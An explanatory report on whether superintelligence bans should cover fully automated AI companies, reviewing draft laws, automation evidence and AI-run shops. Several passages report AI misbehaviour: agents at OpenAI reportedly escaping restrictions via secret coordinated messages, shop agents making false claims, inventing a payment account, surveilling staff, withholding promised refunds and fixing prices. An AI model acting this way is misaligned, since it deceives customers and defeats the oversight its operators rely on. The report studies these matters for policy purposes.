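# Fully automated AI companies as the object of a superintelligence ban

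## What a superintelligence ban could apply to

A superintelligence ban is a law or treaty that forbids people to develop AI far more capable than humans, and usually to run it as well. Campaigners, legislators and researchers have proposed several since late 2025, and they have mostly aimed them at AI systems or at the training that produces such systems. A ban could instead aim at an organization. The obvious candidate is the fully automated company, in which AI agents do all or almost all of the research, management and operations, whatever the company's legal form. (An AI agent is software that pursues goals by taking actions over many steps without a human directing each one.)

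A law's regulated unit is the thing its duties or prohibitions apply to. A law on medicines can apply to a substance, to its sale, or to the pharmacy, and each choice covers people the others miss. The choice is harder for AI because the same software can be the product, the seller, and most of the company's workforce.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known call for a ban is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. The one-sentence statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. More than 70,000 people have signed it, including 5,000 through a petition with the same text by the campaign group Ekō.

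The signatories want a ban that could be lifted, though they don't specify who would certify the consensus or how large a public majority would be enough. Public opinion at the time was against lifting it. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger thezvi, cites the organisers' own polling, in which 64% agreed with the Statement and 5% supported the status quo.

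In a short preamble, the institute defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive ...". A program that beats every chess player doesn't meet this definition, and neither does one that merely equals a good professional in every field. The definition covers only performance, so it leaves open whether the AI is one trained model, a model plus its tools, or many models working together. It is also unclear whether "all humans" means each human individually or humans working in teams and institutions. These ambiguities matter little in a petition, but a court would have to resolve them before convicting anyone.

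The word "superintelligence" now has more than one meaning in Washington. President Trump said in September 2026 that he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" "makes it sound fake", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). That usage would cover any chatbot. The people drafting bans use the word in a sense much closer to the Statement's.

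### One model in three forms

A large model that a laboratory has just finished training is a file of weights, the hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers that training has adjusted and that determine how the model behaves. The file does nothing until someone runs it. Anyone with access can copy, steal or delete it, and its makers know roughly how much computation went into training it. A rule for models would typically apply at this stage, for example by forbidding anyone to train a model with more than some amount of computation.

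An operator can turn a model into an agent by loading its weights onto chips and adding software that lets it run code, search the web, send messages, spend money and keep notes, with each result feeding into the next step. The weights stay the same, but what the agent can do depends on its tools as well as its training. A rule for systems applies to the model, chips and software working together. Regulators would have to test this system, because they could no longer judge it by the size of the training run alone.

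Finally, the operator starts 100,000 copies and gives them a laboratory to run. Some propose experiments, others write code or check results, a few pay the cloud bills and deal with suppliers, and a handful decide what the rest should work on. Running around the clock, the copies work a total of 16.8 million hours a week, as many as 420,000 people working forty hours each, though a badly coordinated laboratory can waste nearly all of those hours. Nobody has yet changed the model's weights, and an inspector who tested one copy alone would get the same score as before.

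If that score is roughly the level of a competent researcher, well short of superintelligence, someone who looks only at the file will conclude that the laboratory is not superintelligent. Someone who looks at systems must first decide whether 100,000 copies that share a task list are one system or 100,000. Only a rule for organizations starts with the laboratory as a whole.

A reasonable objection to treating an automated company as a superintelligence is that human organizations already do things no individual can, such as designing an airliner, and nobody thinks an aircraft manufacturer is a superintelligence. If size and division of labour were enough, a ban would also cover many ordinary large companies. The answer has to be that the staff make the difference. An aircraft manufacturer works at human speed and depends at every level on people who can refuse an order, talk to a journalist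 or go to prison. A laboratory staffed by copies of an AI may have neither constraint. This is a reason to worry about automated companies even if they fall short of the Statement's definition, but the signatories gave a different reason, so a drafter would have to argue for this one separately.

Politicians have already used collectives of AI agents as an example. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes an episode at OpenAI that became public in July 2026. According to the release, more than 1,000 AI agents found a way onto the internet, sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages and coordinated to break the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The release is advocacy, and because humans manage OpenAI, the episode doesn't show an automated company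 at work. But it does show a control problem at the level of the group, which a test of a single agent could easily have missed.

### Corporations, firms and the people in charge

A ban on a kind of company needs more precise terms than "company". A corporation is a legal person, which means it can own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. Alfaro Águila-Real, in *Corporations Are Not Firms*, an essay for the Oxford law faculty's blog, describes it as a separate pool of assets and debts. The legal person owns the pool directly, and the shareholders own it indirectly, as members of the corporation.

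Those shareholders are the owners in the everyday sense. They normally have limited liability, so they lose only what they invested if the company cannot pay its debts. If an investor puts $1 million into an AI laboratory and the laboratory causes $1 billion of damage, the investor normally loses no more than the $1 million. The victims can claim only the corporation's own assets.

Shareholders appoint directors, who take the major decisions and act in the corporation's name. Directors usually hire managers to run the business from day to day, though in a small company one person may be owner, director and manager. Alfaro Águila-Real argues that directors need wide discretion because shareholders are many, inexperienced and hard to coordinate. He also points out that a corporation cannot sign anything itself, so it has to create offices and fill them with individuals who act for it. Company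 law has therefore long assumed that humans fill these offices. AI agents challenge that assumption, and a Delaware draft bill of June 2026 would even create a company form for AI management.

A firm, unlike a corporation, is an economic unit that combines labour, capital and land to produce goods or services for a market. In legal terms, it is a bundle of contracts. The American scholar Bainbridge holds that a corporation is merely a name for such a bundle and that nobody can own it. Alfaro Águila-Real replies that this is true of firms but not of corporations. The distinction is useful whatever one's view of shareholders' rights. As he notes, many firms are not organized as corporations, and many corporations are not businesses.

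The laboratory of 100,000 copies shows why this matters for a ban. Its founders could put the weights in one corporation, the contracts for computing power in a second, and the customers and bank account in a third. These three legal persons, perhaps in three countries, would be one firm economically, but none of them would look much like an automated AI laboratory. A ban on corporations of a certain kind would encourage this kind of restructuring. A ban on firms is harder to evade, but it needs a test for when separate legal persons count as one enterprise. Because the firm has no legal personality of its own, any fine or court order must still apply to a person the law recognizes.

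### What the existing drafts forbid

In the United States, the leading proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September 2026 and unveiled on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The bill regulates AI systems. According to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026), it bans building or deploying any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or any system that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

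This is a lower bar than the Statement's, and Sanders and Casar's earlier one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set it lower still. The summary included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The clause about modification is sensible, since it covers a model that needs only a software wrapper to become a dangerous agent. But banning systems that only match human performance is drastic. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released Astra, and Axios reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, thought it might qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI at human level across all cognitive domains. If it did qualify, the summary's wording would have outlawed a product already on sale.

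The prohibition in the bill's summary applies to any "person or entity", with up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty", meaning forced dissolution, for entities. The sponsors would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more arithmetic operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has staff and rules. After that, Stan reports, a company would need a charter from the department before it could build or sell advanced AI. The charter requirement is a form of entity-based regulation, in which duties depend on what a company is and does, but it applies to AI developers in general because of what they make, regardless of how much of their own work they have handed to AI. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gave the bill long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress.

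A milder Senate bill, S.2938, would only set a condition on deployment. In the text reproduced by congress.wiki, anyone who deploys an advanced AI system must comply with the bill's duties for developers or face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. Here too, the rule applies to the system.

The British proposal, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, is more elaborate. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted it with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in September 2026. The bill defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the country's security through its capabilities to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. This definition makes no comparison with human intelligence. The bill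 makes it an offence to develop a superintelligence, intentionally or recklessly, or to deploy or operate one. The maximum penalty for an individual is life imprisonment. A company faces a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and the court must also order the forfeiture of relevant model weights, code and hardware.

ControlAI's draft defines an "AI system" as one that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify in advance. The definition doesn't limit a system to one model or one machine. A prosecutor could therefore argue that 100,000 coordinating copies are a single system, and a defence lawyer would presumably answer that an organization which uses AI systems is not itself one. The draft doesn't settle the point, and a court is unlikely to have to soon, because private members' bills very rarely become law, as Out-Law's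 *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked for government backing, but the government declined, calling the ban the wrong approach.

At the international level, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a full treaty design in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, presented at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. The treaty would apply to training runs, computer chips and research. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit any training run above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders bill, and would have to approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep more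 than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored facilities. Because better algorithms allow the same amount of training to produce more capable AI every year, states would also restrict research that leads toward superintelligence.

This would affect the laboratory of copies only indirectly. If its model predates the treaty, running more copies breaks no limit on training, and Scher and colleagues deliberately allow people to keep using existing AI. The copies would almost certainly need more than 16 chips, so inspectors would know where they were. Whether the work could continue would then depend on what the copies were researching. Scher and colleagues hope to avoid this situation by halting progress before anyone builds AI that can automate AI research, and they concede that advances in capability could make their plan less effective.

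Each of these proposals would prohibit a system, a training run or a kind of research, and none names automated companies as something to prohibit. For the Sanders bill, this reading relies on the sponsors' summary and press accounts. A company can be the defendant under these proposals and, in the American case, the holder of a charter.

The British draft comes closest. It makes "automated AI research and development" an offence in itself, and its examples include AI that manages or carries out research workflows from end to end, which describes the laboratory of copies rather well. But the offence applies only where AI shapes the aims or methods of the research and no human has specified or approved them before each material stage. The draft's definition of dangerous skills disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory". The research offence has no such proviso, so a laboratory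 that kept one employee to click "approve" at every stage could argue that it was not automated. The offence also would not cover a company of AI agents that traded commodities or designed drugs but did no AI research, however few humans it had.

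## What a company of AI agents can do, and how close such companies are

Whether a ban needs to cover the laboratory of copies depends on how much more the laboratory could do than a single copy. Each copy was about as good as a competent researcher, so for the laboratory to be far better than that, the gain would have to come from the copies working together as an organization.

### Patel's five advantages

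In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) imagines a company whose workers and managers are all AIs that can do basically any job a human can. He thinks people pay too much attention to how clever each AI will be and too little to what follows from its being software. He says he is only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

The first advantage Patel describes is copying. An AI company needs only more chips to add another brilliant engineer, whereas a human company has to find one, outbid rivals and wait while the newcomer learns the codebase. Because the AI company can spread the cost of training over thousands of copies, it can teach the original more than any human would have time to learn. It can also copy a whole team that works well together and assign the copies to a thousand projects. Patel expects an even larger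 effect on management. Copies of one AI chief executive could replace all of Google's 30,000 middle managers, review every change to the code and handle every negotiation.

Patel adds that such a company would not have what economists call the principal-agent problem, in which employees pursue their own interests at the company's expense. This is the essay's weakest claim, because copies of a model share whatever aims its training produced, and those may differ from the company's. In the OpenAI episode that Sanders's office described, more than 1,000 agents coordinated well, but against the company's restrictions.

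The second advantage is merging. A central AI could absorb what every copy has learned, whereas a human chief executive knows the company through filtered reports and meetings. The copies' knowledge could reach the central AI through written summaries, exchanges of the numerical representations that models use internally, or direct changes to its weights. Patel concludes that there would be almost no miscommunication.

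The third is scaling. Any role costs only the computing power it uses, so the company can spend as much on thinking through a decision as the decision is worth. Patel suggests that Google could sensibly spend $100 billion a year on running its AI chief executive, which might simulate years of market developments before making an acquisition. Distilling means training smaller, cheaper models to imitate the large one, each specialized in a job such as running a data centre.

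Patel considers the last advantage, evolving, the most profound. He quotes the essayist Gwern Branwen, who asks why outstanding corporations haven't cloned themselves and taken over every market. Branwen answers that corporations consist of people, and nobody can copy people or the culture they create together. The owners of an AI company could copy it whole, start a hundred versions in different industries, keep the most successful and copy those again.

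Even in Patel's account, a company's internal plans need an outside test of whether they work. He expects profits and losses to keep providing that test, so one giant firm need not take over the economy. He also expects the principal-agent problem to get worse at the top, since the AI managers would know everything about the company and the shareholders roughly nothing. That would make it harder for owners to keep an automated company under control.

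### Collective superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence combines many lesser minds into a system that far outperforms any existing one. A quality superintelligence is as fast as a human but thinks much better.

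Ordinary corporations come closest to collective superintelligence, according to AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk to newcomers. A corporation can develop a smartphone or run a worldwide chain of coffee shops because people can divide the work into tasks that individuals can do. But Bostrom reserves the term for systems much more powerful than any current human group. Corporations also fall short in speed and quality. No number of programmers could write an operating system in a minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent Einstein's theory of general relativity.

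An automated company would greatly loosen the first of these limits, because software can run faster than people and doesn't sleep. The problem with the physicists is harder to solve, because ten thousand copies of one average physicist might do even worse than ten thousand different ones. The copies would all have the same education and tend to get stuck in the same places.

Suppose one agent has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and a correct solution is easy to recognize. If 500 copies try and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3%. If they all fail because the solution needs an idea the model never has, 500 attempts are no better than one. Real problems fall between these two cases.

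So an organization could be superintelligent even if none of its models is, but only at tasks that can be split into parts, or tasks where it can try many times and tell which attempt worked. These include a lot of engineering and a fair amount of science, but probably not "essentially all cognitive tasks", as the *Statement on Superintelligence* requires. The Sanders bill requires superiority only in most domains or tasks, which such a company could reach much sooner.

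### The last human tasks

How fast would it be? Suppose a project takes people 100 hours, and AI takes over a share f of that work and does it s times as fast. The remaining share, 1 − f, takes as long as before. The new duration, as a fraction of the old, is (1 − f) + f/s, which gives:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, after the engineer Gene Amdahl, who used the same reasoning in 1967 to argue that extra processors speed up a program only as far as its undivided parts allow. With AI that works 50 times as fast as people, the 100-hour project looks like this:

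| Share automated (f) | Human hours left | AI hours | Total hours | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 1.8 | 11.8 | about 8.5 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 1.98 | 2.98 | about 34 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 50 |

At 90% automation, people account for 85% of the time the project takes. Making the AI twice as fast would raise the speed-up only from 8.5 to about 9.2, while automating half of the remaining human work would raise it to 14.5. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, similarly warns in its own estimate of AI's effect on productivity that as AI speeds up some tasks, others may become bottlenecks.

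The more a company automates, the more human oversight slows it down, which is a problem for a ban. If the last hour of human work in the project is someone reading the results and deciding whether to continue, removing that person raises the company's speed from 34 to 50 times that of humans. A company in a race would be tempted to remove the person a regulator would presumably most like to keep.

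The formula assumes that tasks happen one after another, although people and AIs often work at the same time. It also assumes that all automated work runs at a single speed and is as good as human work, and it leaves out the time agents spend coordinating. Some delays also have nothing to do with people. If an experiment needs three weeks on the available chips, automating the staff won't shorten it, so a laboratory with no humans could still fall well short of 50.

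The bottleneck formula also assumes that a company keeps doing the same mix of work. In July 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published an analysis by its researcher Thomas Kwa that drops this assumption. Anthropic had said that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, then under the bottleneck formula even infinitely fast coding could only double their output. Kwa used a standard economic model in which researchers shift towards work that now takes less time, such as projects that need more code and less deliberation. In that model output grows by a factor of 8 to the power of one half, or about 2.8. He points out that under a strict bottleneck the amount of code could not have more than doubled.

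This is a good reason to doubt the strictest reading of the formula. But it counts lines of code, and AI tends to write more lines than a person would for the same function. Some of its code is also for features that nobody would have bothered to build before. Kwa acknowledges this, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion.

### When teams of agents help

The company Patel describes has nearly perfect internal communication. Existing teams of agents mostly send each other text, and experiments in 2025 and 2026 show how much can go wrong.

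Anthropic reported an early success in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025). A lead agent divided a research question into parts, gave each to a subagent with its own search tools, and combined the answers. On Anthropic's internal test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, which is easy to divide up and slow to do in sequence. The team used about 15 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) as an ordinary chat. On a separate web-browsing test, token use by itself explained 80% of the variation in performance, so much of a team's advantage may come from using more tokens.

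*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu, Park and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, using the same tools and token budgets, across 180 combinations of design, model and task. On financial analysis, a team with a central coordinator did 80.9% better than one agent. On a planning task in which every step changes what is possible next, all the teams did worse than one agent, by 39% to 70%. Agents that worked separately and never checked each other amplified errors 17.2 times, by the paper's measure, and a coordinator reduced this to 4.4 times. Teams tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. If that holds for newer models, the case for large teams weakens as individual agents improve, at least on tasks of this size.

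In January 2026 the software company Cursor described in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* how it had set hundreds of agents to work on programs such as a web browser. At first the agents had equal roles and claimed tasks by locking a shared file, but twenty agents slowed to the pace of two or three because most were waiting for the lock. When Cursor loosened the rules, the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Cursor then divided them into planners, who created tasks, and workers, who did them. The browser project then grew to more than a million lines of code in about a week.

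Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, ran into a different problem the next month. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026) describes how he had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a processor. The compiler was about 100,000 lines long, cost roughly $20,000 and could compile the Linux operating system. The copies worked well together while there were hundreds of separate tests to fix. But compiling Linux was a single large task, so every copy found the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini solved this by having an existing compiler handle most of the files, so that each copy could look for bugs in a different part of Linux.

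In both projects, the agents wrote the code and a human worked out why the organization had stalled. Patel expects copying to transform this management work most, but in early 2026 people were still doing the difficult part of it.

Errors that agents share are harder to fix through better organization. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different developers. Copies of a single model are likely to make even more similar errors, so having them review each other's work provides much less independent checking than the number of reviewers suggests.

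### Shops run by AI

A few real businesses already have an AI in charge. Most of them come from Andon Labs, a start-up that tests how agents behave when they run companies.

In Project Vend, an early test that Anthropic described in June 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic let a Claude agent run a small vending shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers over the office chat system, while humans restocked the fridge. The shop lost money. The agent sold metal cubes for less than they cost, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and for a time told customers to pay into an account that it had made up. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online. Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* also reports that the agent at one point claimed to be a person who would deliver orders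 in a blue blazer.

In a second phase, which Anthropic reported in December 2025, the company used newer models and gave the shopkeeper an AI chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents were Claude models and too eager to please, so the chief executive shared the weakness it was supposed to correct. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), Wall Street Journal reporters talked one of these machines into giving away its entire stock.

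Agents have done better in simulations. In February 2025, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs published *Vending-Bench*, a test in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine over many months, starting with $500 and paying a daily fee of $2. The best model finished with an average of about $2,200, against $844 for the one human who tried it. Every model also had runs that collapsed, typically after it misread a delivery date and never recovered. In a harder version that lasts a simulated year, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 in February 2026, while Andon Labs estimated that a good player could make around $63,000. The company also reported behavior that might worry a regulator more than the profits. The agent promised refunds it didn't pay and, when it competed against other agents, organized price-fixing.

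The most ambitious test is Andon Market, a boutique that opened in San Francisco in April 2026. Its owners gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit (KTVU, *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*). Luna picks the products and sets the prices (Bloomberg, *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles*, 2026). It also handles hiring, stock and suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves (Axios, *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026).

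Andon's businesses share a design, which Fortune (2026) outlined in June. A lead agent acts as chief executive, and sub-agents handle purchasing, logistics and messages to customers. To hire a barista for a café, the lead agent advertised the job, screened CVs, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers. Andon co-founder Petersson describes the aim as zero human decision-makers, though the businesses would still have many human workers.

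The results have been poor. Luna got staff schedules wrong and placed large, unnecessary orders. It forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, also lists false statements about the store, surveillance of employees and an attempt to hire someone in Afghanistan. By September the shop was losing money fast and had no customers when a reporter visited, according to Slashdot. Schäfer also reports losses, though the staff seem content.

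Andon's café in Stockholm, run by an agent called Mona, is doing little better. Tuutti (2026) reported in November, in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days the agent's running costs equal or exceed the takings.

The shops are also less autonomous than they sound. In August Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. It had forgotten the lateness policy it had written itself and needed a reminder, as Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. Humans reviewed the recommendation and carried out the dismissal, according to Pandey (2026) in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*. The experiment also showed that agents find it hard to act without a direct prompt, which is a serious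 handicap in a manager, who has to notice most problems in a shop without being told.

These failures are hard to interpret. Many boutiques with human managers lose money in their first year, and Andon hasn't run an identical shop nearby with a human manager for comparison. A shop is also an awkward test of what software can do, because so much depends on location, taste and physical work. An online business, or one that sells software, would suit an agent better.

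### Laboratories that automate their own research

The companies that build the most capable AI use it far more effectively than other companies do, mostly for their own research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, January 2026), a report on an expert workshop, described AI systems as an increasingly integral part of the research process at leading companies. It noted that some observers took this as a sign that full automation was coming.

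By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to figures published by the company and reported by Fortune (2026). By that measure, agents were doing about three-quarters of the work. The median researcher by agent use was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Outside research, the average lawyer or recruiter at OpenAI now produces more than 85% of their AI output with Codex, the company's agent, rather than with a chatbot. These figures measure how much AI the company uses and are weak evidence of who decides what the agents should do. OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration* (2026), found that the agents' performance was still uneven.

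The best evidence on whether all this speeds up research comes from Anthropic. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked inside the company for eleven weeks from August to October 2026, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The speedup could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026).

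The main public measurement is an index that combines scores on many tests. The scores of Anthropic's models on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that this estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 under different analysis choices, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the change. It guesses, with what it calls substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

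Outsiders have to take part of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and that it removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. That is plausible, and it also suggests that the company thinks its methods work.

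A doubling may sound modest next to the speed-ups in the table above. But Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that it implies a much larger effect on the researchers themselves. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.) Her argument goes in steps:

1. Models improve partly because companies use more computation to train them and partly because researchers find better methods. If only the methods are speeding up, they must be improving two to three times as fast as before for overall progress to double.
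2. Researchers need computation to test their ideas, and extra labour doesn't provide it. If labour and experiments matter about equally, labour must speed up by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. She ends up at about 10 times.

Anthropic's staff have informally reported a gain of around 12 times. This is surprisingly close to Cotra's estimate, though she calls hers very uncertain, and people often misjudge how much AI helps them. The second step is the bottleneck argument again, with computation as the bottleneck instead of human labour. A company can speed up its researchers tenfold and still only double its rate of progress.

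Anthropic is still not a fully automated company. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers spoke of "signs of life". People still choose the main directions. It isn't clear how long that will last, because according to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Anthropic said in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration through AI, and Cotra reads METR's findings as a sign that it had already met it.

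The month before, however, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research. AI was automating parts of the work, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computation and organizational effort.

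This is consistent with the company's other well-known figure. AI generates 75% of Google's new code, up from 25% in October 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*, and human developers then review it. An agent can write nearly all of a change and still need someone to point out halfway through that it has misunderstood the problem. The bottleneck formula also requires the share of working time that people still spend, which neither figure provides. If humans did all the work on 88% of the changes, the overall speedup would be only 14% even if AI did the rest instantly, but if they spent only a few minutes steering each of those changes, the gain could be many times larger. Anyone writing a legal test for automation will have the same trouble choosing a number.

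Google's position may also be shifting. In an interview published on 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term here means AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is much weaker than AI that improves itself unaided. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* adds that agents already control some of the computing power used to develop Gemini. The October report deserves more weight than the interview because it made a measured claim about overall speed, while the interview gave a general impression. But the report covers a period that ended before the interview, and two months can matter in this field.

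The agents in the shops and laboratories either work with little human direction or do valuable work, but not both. Luna runs a business mostly on its own but can't make it profitable. At Anthropic and Google, agents do valuable technical work very quickly, but people choose the projects and watch for mistakes. The difference lies mainly in the work rather than the models, since Luna also runs on Claude. Agents doing laboratory research have clear tests, expert colleagues and someone who notices when they go wrong, while an agent managing a shop has to catch its own mistakes and remember last month's policy.

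If that is right, better long-term judgement in the models would help a shop agent like Luna avoid ordering too many candles, but it would matter far more in the laboratories. A laboratory already has the chips, the money and the technical skill, and it would no longer need the people who now slow it down if its agents could choose their own projects and catch their own mistakes. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd from Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year. Extending a recent trend by a year is a weak method, and the last human tasks may well be the hardest to automate. Still, a fully automated AI company is more likely to develop inside an existing laboratory, one task at a time,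 than to start as a shop.

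## Deciding when a company counts as automated

A laboratory that hands its work to AI one task at a time does not become a fully automated company on any particular day. Legislators have to choose a threshold, and courts have to be able to tell whether a company has crossed it.

China's "one-person companies" (OPCs) show how loose such a category can be. National and local programmes encourage these businesses, which one person or a very small team runs with the help of AI. The legal scholar Junhai Liu finds that officials use the term inconsistently, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Liu on the Legal Status of AI-Empowered One-Person Companies* (2026). Some documents include sole proprietorships and household businesses, while others reserve the term for a limited liability company with a single human shareholder. The difference matters to creditors because a sole proprietor has unlimited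 liability whatever the business is called. Liu wants courts to use the narrow meaning, a registered company that has one shareholder and makes extensive use of AI.

That would help settle who pays the debts, but it is unclear how much use counts as extensive. A translator who drafts all her letters with a chatbot might own an OPC, while a company with two shareholders could never be one, even if it ran a million agents. A definition that depends on the number of owners is little help to anyone who wants to ban a company because of what its AI does. Liu's other suggestions are more useful for that purpose. He would have humans confirm material matters and wants mechanisms for an emergency takeover.

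### Three invented companies

A regulator could measure the share of a company's work that AI does, or the share of its important decisions that a human reviews and understands. It could also find out whether the company would keep running if its staff stopped work, and whether a named human could stop the company. These four tests give different answers for the following three companies.

The first is a laboratory with 3,000 employees that trains its own models. AI writes 95% of its code, and it otherwise resembles Anthropic and OpenAI in the autumn of 2026.

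The second is an online tea shop. Its only owner reads a weekly summary and approves purchases over $1,000. An AI manager does everything else except packing, which a warehouse does under contract.

The third is a research firm with 12 employees. It rents 200,000 agents, which work around the clock on better ways to train AI.

### The share of work done by AI

Most published figures on automation measure how much of the work AI does. A regulator could check them against agent logs, payroll and computing bills, but the figures depend heavily on what counts as work. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works from start to finish with little or no human involvement. At level 3 AI "collaborates", doing large parts of the task under close direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing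 most of the task from a high-level request while a human supervises, corrects and approves.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes the share of research that AI performs. Claude leads 26% of the company's research, the figure in the headline of Campbell's (2026) *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. But Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, point out that AI at least collaborates on more than 90% of it. If a law set the threshold at half of all work, Anthropic would be well below it if the law counted only work that AI leads, and well above it if the law also counted work on which AI collaborates.

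AI's share of the work at the invented laboratory also depends on what the regulator counts. It is 95% if the regulator counts code. If the regulator counts hours, and the laboratory's agents work 3.1 days for every human workday, as OpenAI's do, it is about 76%. It is 26% if only tasks that AI leads count. Code is probably the worst of these measures. One guess, in a post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, is that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code.

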